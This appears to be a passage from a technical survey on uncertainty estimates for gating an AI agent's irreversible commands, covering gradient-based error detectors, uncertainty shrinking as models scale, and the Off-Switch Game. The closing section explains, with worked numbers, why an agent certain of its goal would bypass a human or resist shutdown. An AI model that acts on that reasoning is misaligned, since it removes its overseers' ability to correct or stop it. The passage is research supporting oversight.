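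S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The score is high if the gradient is long and the noise easily changes its direction.

To isolate repeated errors, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions where the answers mostly agreed. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones in this subset.

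| Model and dataset | EPGS | Semantic entropy | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

EPGS beat the best alternative by about 0.12 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but by no more than 0.03 elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70 across three models, including Mistral 7B, compared with between 0.57 and 0.69 for prompting the models to judge their own answers.

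The results also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were right. In a broader test that didn't filter for stubborn errors, EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when the researchers compared answers by meaning, but in only six when they used word overlap.

Liew and colleagues tested whether stubborn errors are sharper than facts by comparing 50 of each, all of which Llama 3 8B had given a probability above 80%. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors, and it correlated strongly with the EPGS score (r = 0.855). But a small difference in confidence could produce the same gap. For a yes-or-no answer, the largest curvature of a single input's loss is approximately p(1 − p)‖J‖². An answer with a probability of 0.95 is therefore 2.4 times as sharp as one with a probability of 0.98 if ‖J‖ is the same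 for both. A fairer test would compare facts and errors with the same probability.

The theory behind EPGS also has gaps. The proof that links the score to the Hessian assumes that g is zero, yet the score multiplies by the length of g. The proof also assumes small noise, but on Llama 3 8B the noise was about 14 times as long as the embeddings. Replacing the noise with an irrelevant sentence such as "I just drank a coffee" gave almost the same AUROC on TriviaQA (0.809, compared with 0.813 for noise). EPGS may therefore measure how much the gradient depends on the question's wording, which could be useful even if it isn't local curvature.

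### Why sharp can mean both wrong and well determined

EPGS treats sharpness as a sign of error, while a Laplace approximation treats directions of high curvature as well determined. These claims are compatible because they concern different losses. Laplace uses H, the curvature of the loss summed over the training data, while EPGS uses the loss on one new input, with the model's own answer as the label. That loss is sharp if the output is sensitive to the weights, and the same sensitivity raises the Laplace variance.

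If the Gaussian is equally wide in every direction, the logit variance v is ‖J‖²/λ. The sharpness p(1 − p)‖J‖² is then 2λ times the earlier approximation to the BALD score, p(1 − p)v/2, so both scores give the same ranking of inputs to the same model. The rankings can differ once the covariance includes the training curvature. The table compares three of the earlier commands, each with a logit of 2.0 and λ = 1.

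| Input | Sharpness of its own loss | Laplace logit variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar service | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| (3, 0), familiar service | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| (0, 1), unfamiliar service | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Sharpness alone would flag (3, 0), even though hundreds of examples constrain its weight, and would not distinguish between the other two. The Laplace approximation gives the unfamiliar service the highest uncertainty.

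Both scores could flag a falsehood that the model memorised from one odd example, but they should miss a falsehood that many documents repeat. Liew and colleagues' hypothesis implies that broad support makes a region flat whether or not the claim is true. They also acknowledge that EPGS may flag rare facts, which a model often has to memorise. Their comparison didn't include a Laplace score, so it is unclear how well one would rank stubborn errors.

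In the broader test, EPGS scored 0.76 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the gradient score of Grünefeld and colleagues was close to guessing. The models and labels differed, but the choice of gradient may also matter. EPGS uses the gradient of the log-probability, which equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. This division makes the gradient ten times as long for an answer with a probability of 0.1, so EPGS also responds to ordinary doubt. Applying EPGS to an agent would take more work. It relies on finding a key name, and Liew and colleagues describe code generation as an open challenge.

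### Learning from labelled errors

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) use labelled answers to learn which gradients accompany errors. For each question, they compute the gradient of the loss on a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", in every layer. They average the gradients separately for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined. A small classifier then predicts the outcome for a new question from how closely the question's gradients align with these averages. Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights and four sets of questions, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.78 and 0.86.

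The labels supply outside information that a posterior lacks. If they cover firmly learned falsehoods, the classifier might learn to recognise similar ones, but the researchers didn't test such errors separately. Because the reply is fixed, the gradient doesn't depend on which command the agent chose, so a gate would give the same score to two different commands proposed in the same situation.

Fonseca and colleagues also train a detector on labelled errors. A judge model labels the answers by comparing them with reference evidence. The detector uses signals from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers. Part of the evaluation used questions about events after the model's training, where wrong answers are mostly fabrications, so that part provides little evidence of how well the detector catches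 errors copied from training data.

A model's internal signals can sometimes indicate uncertainty even when its answers don't. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) show a maths question to which a model with 0.5 billion weights repeatedly gave the same wrong answer while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. One example from one small model doesn't show how often a detector could rely on such signals.

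### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

Larger models may show less epistemic uncertainty for reasons unrelated to how much they know. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. Suppose half of a large pool of models are certain of one command and half are certain of another, so the BALD score is one bit. If we average the predictions within random groups of 64 models and treat each group as a single model, nearly every group gives each command a probability near 50%. The BALD score across groups falls to about 0.01 bits. The total uncertainty is still one bit, but nearly all of it now counts as aleatoric. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may similarly average over its internal parts.

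In Kirsch's experiments with digit classifiers, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for separating digits from clothes improved slightly, so the lower scores didn't harm the ranking. But when Kirsch averaged photograph classifiers in groups, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers slowly declined as the groups grew. Kirsch also recovered much of the lost mutual information by splitting one wide digit classifier into ten sub-networks, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

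Later work provides partial evidence for the collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty fell slowly as vision transformers got larger. In ResNets, another type of image network, uncertainty rose with size under one method and stayed roughly flat under another.

They also fitted a Laplace approximation to adapters on Phi-2, a small language model, and found that its uncertainty stayed flat as they added fine-tuning data. They suspect that Phi-2's vast pretraining data left little for fine-tuning to change. The prior may also have dominated, as it can in Laplace-LoRA. A flat score isn't necessarily wrong, since *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs cases in which adding familiar data increases the true epistemic uncertainty. But a company couldn't use such a score to decide whether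 labelling more commands would help.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They measured disagreement by how much pooling several models' predictions reduced the loss. In the six model families they fitted, each tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 17% to 37%. The avoidable error that remained after pooling fell faster, by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

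Those figures come mostly from models trained separately or with different recipes. When models shared the first half of their training, the fitted trend implied that about 63% of the disagreement was lost. Pairs of LoRA adapters trained on a late checkpoint disagreed only a quarter to half as much as fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that second-order methods around one solution, including Laplace, face a similar limitation, but they didn't measure it. If all scores shrink by the same factor, their ranking stays the same, but a threshold taken from a smaller model would stop too few commands.

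### Whether a ranking is enough

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic numbers doesn't suit agents that interact with people, partly because the definitions conflict. If only two models remain plausible, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no", epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement, as in the BALD score, but near its minimum when defined as the number of plausible models. In the migration example, some researchers would call the error aleatoric because no model of the chosen type could remove it, while others would call it epistemic because a better type of model could.

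The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear when an agent can interact with the user. If a request leaves out information, the resulting uncertainty looks irreducible when the conversation is fixed, but the agent can reduce it if it can ask a question. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend research on detecting incomplete requests, choosing follow-up questions, and explaining in words which possibilities remain.

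The best reply is that a gate needs only a ranking. If wrong commands get higher scores than right ones, it doesn't matter whether the score fits a particular definition of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that a number with a threshold is simpler when another automated system has to act on it. Toure and Stephens' results on retinal photographs also support the reply, because epistemic scores worked better than total uncertainty for selecting which cases to defer.

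This reply works for choosing which commands to hold under a fixed review budget, but the cost rule also needs a probability. Software that has held a command still has to choose between asking the user, reading documentation and calling an engineer. A ranking also misses mistakes that leave the score low. A company could use a number to decide whether to hold a command, then give the reviewer a written explanation of what is in doubt.

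### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent also needs a reason to accept a person's decision to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but may be unsure what the human values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off, which has a value of zero.

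Suppose the robot estimates that a deletion has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Deleting immediately has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the user knows the true value and chooses rationally, waiting for the user's decision is worth 9, because the user will stop a harmful deletion. Even if the user makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.1 − 0.5 = 7.6, so the robot should still wait.

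Now suppose the robot is certain that the deletion is worth 4. If the user would wrongly stop it 10% of the time, deferring has an expected value of only 3.6, so the robot does better by bypassing the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences has a reason to bypass the human unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. An agent that is certain of a wrong objective is therefore dangerous, because it would treat a correction as the person's mistake.

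Uncertainty about facts has a different effect from uncertainty about goals. An agent certain that its goal is to free storage may not know which of two volumes is larger. It has a reason to look up the sizes or ask someone who knows them, but no reason to accept a decision to keep both. In the game, the robot also has a reason to wait if a person may know something that makes its plan disastrous, but that reason disappears once the robot learns the fact. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, the person's decision to stop it is evidence about the goal.

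In the gate described earlier, the curvature of the prediction loss measures how well the training data determine the probability that a command would count as safe. The curvature of a prediction loss doesn't measure this uncertainty about goals. A company could come closer to measuring it by fitting a Laplace approximation to a reward model, which predicts the outputs that people prefer. But that would describe uncertainty about recorded ratings and miss anything the raters consistently misjudged. The agent would also need to use that uncertainty when choosing actions, or it would have no reason to wait.

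The software that holds a command therefore can't rely on the agent to wait, which is another reason for the gate to cover every route to an irreversible action.
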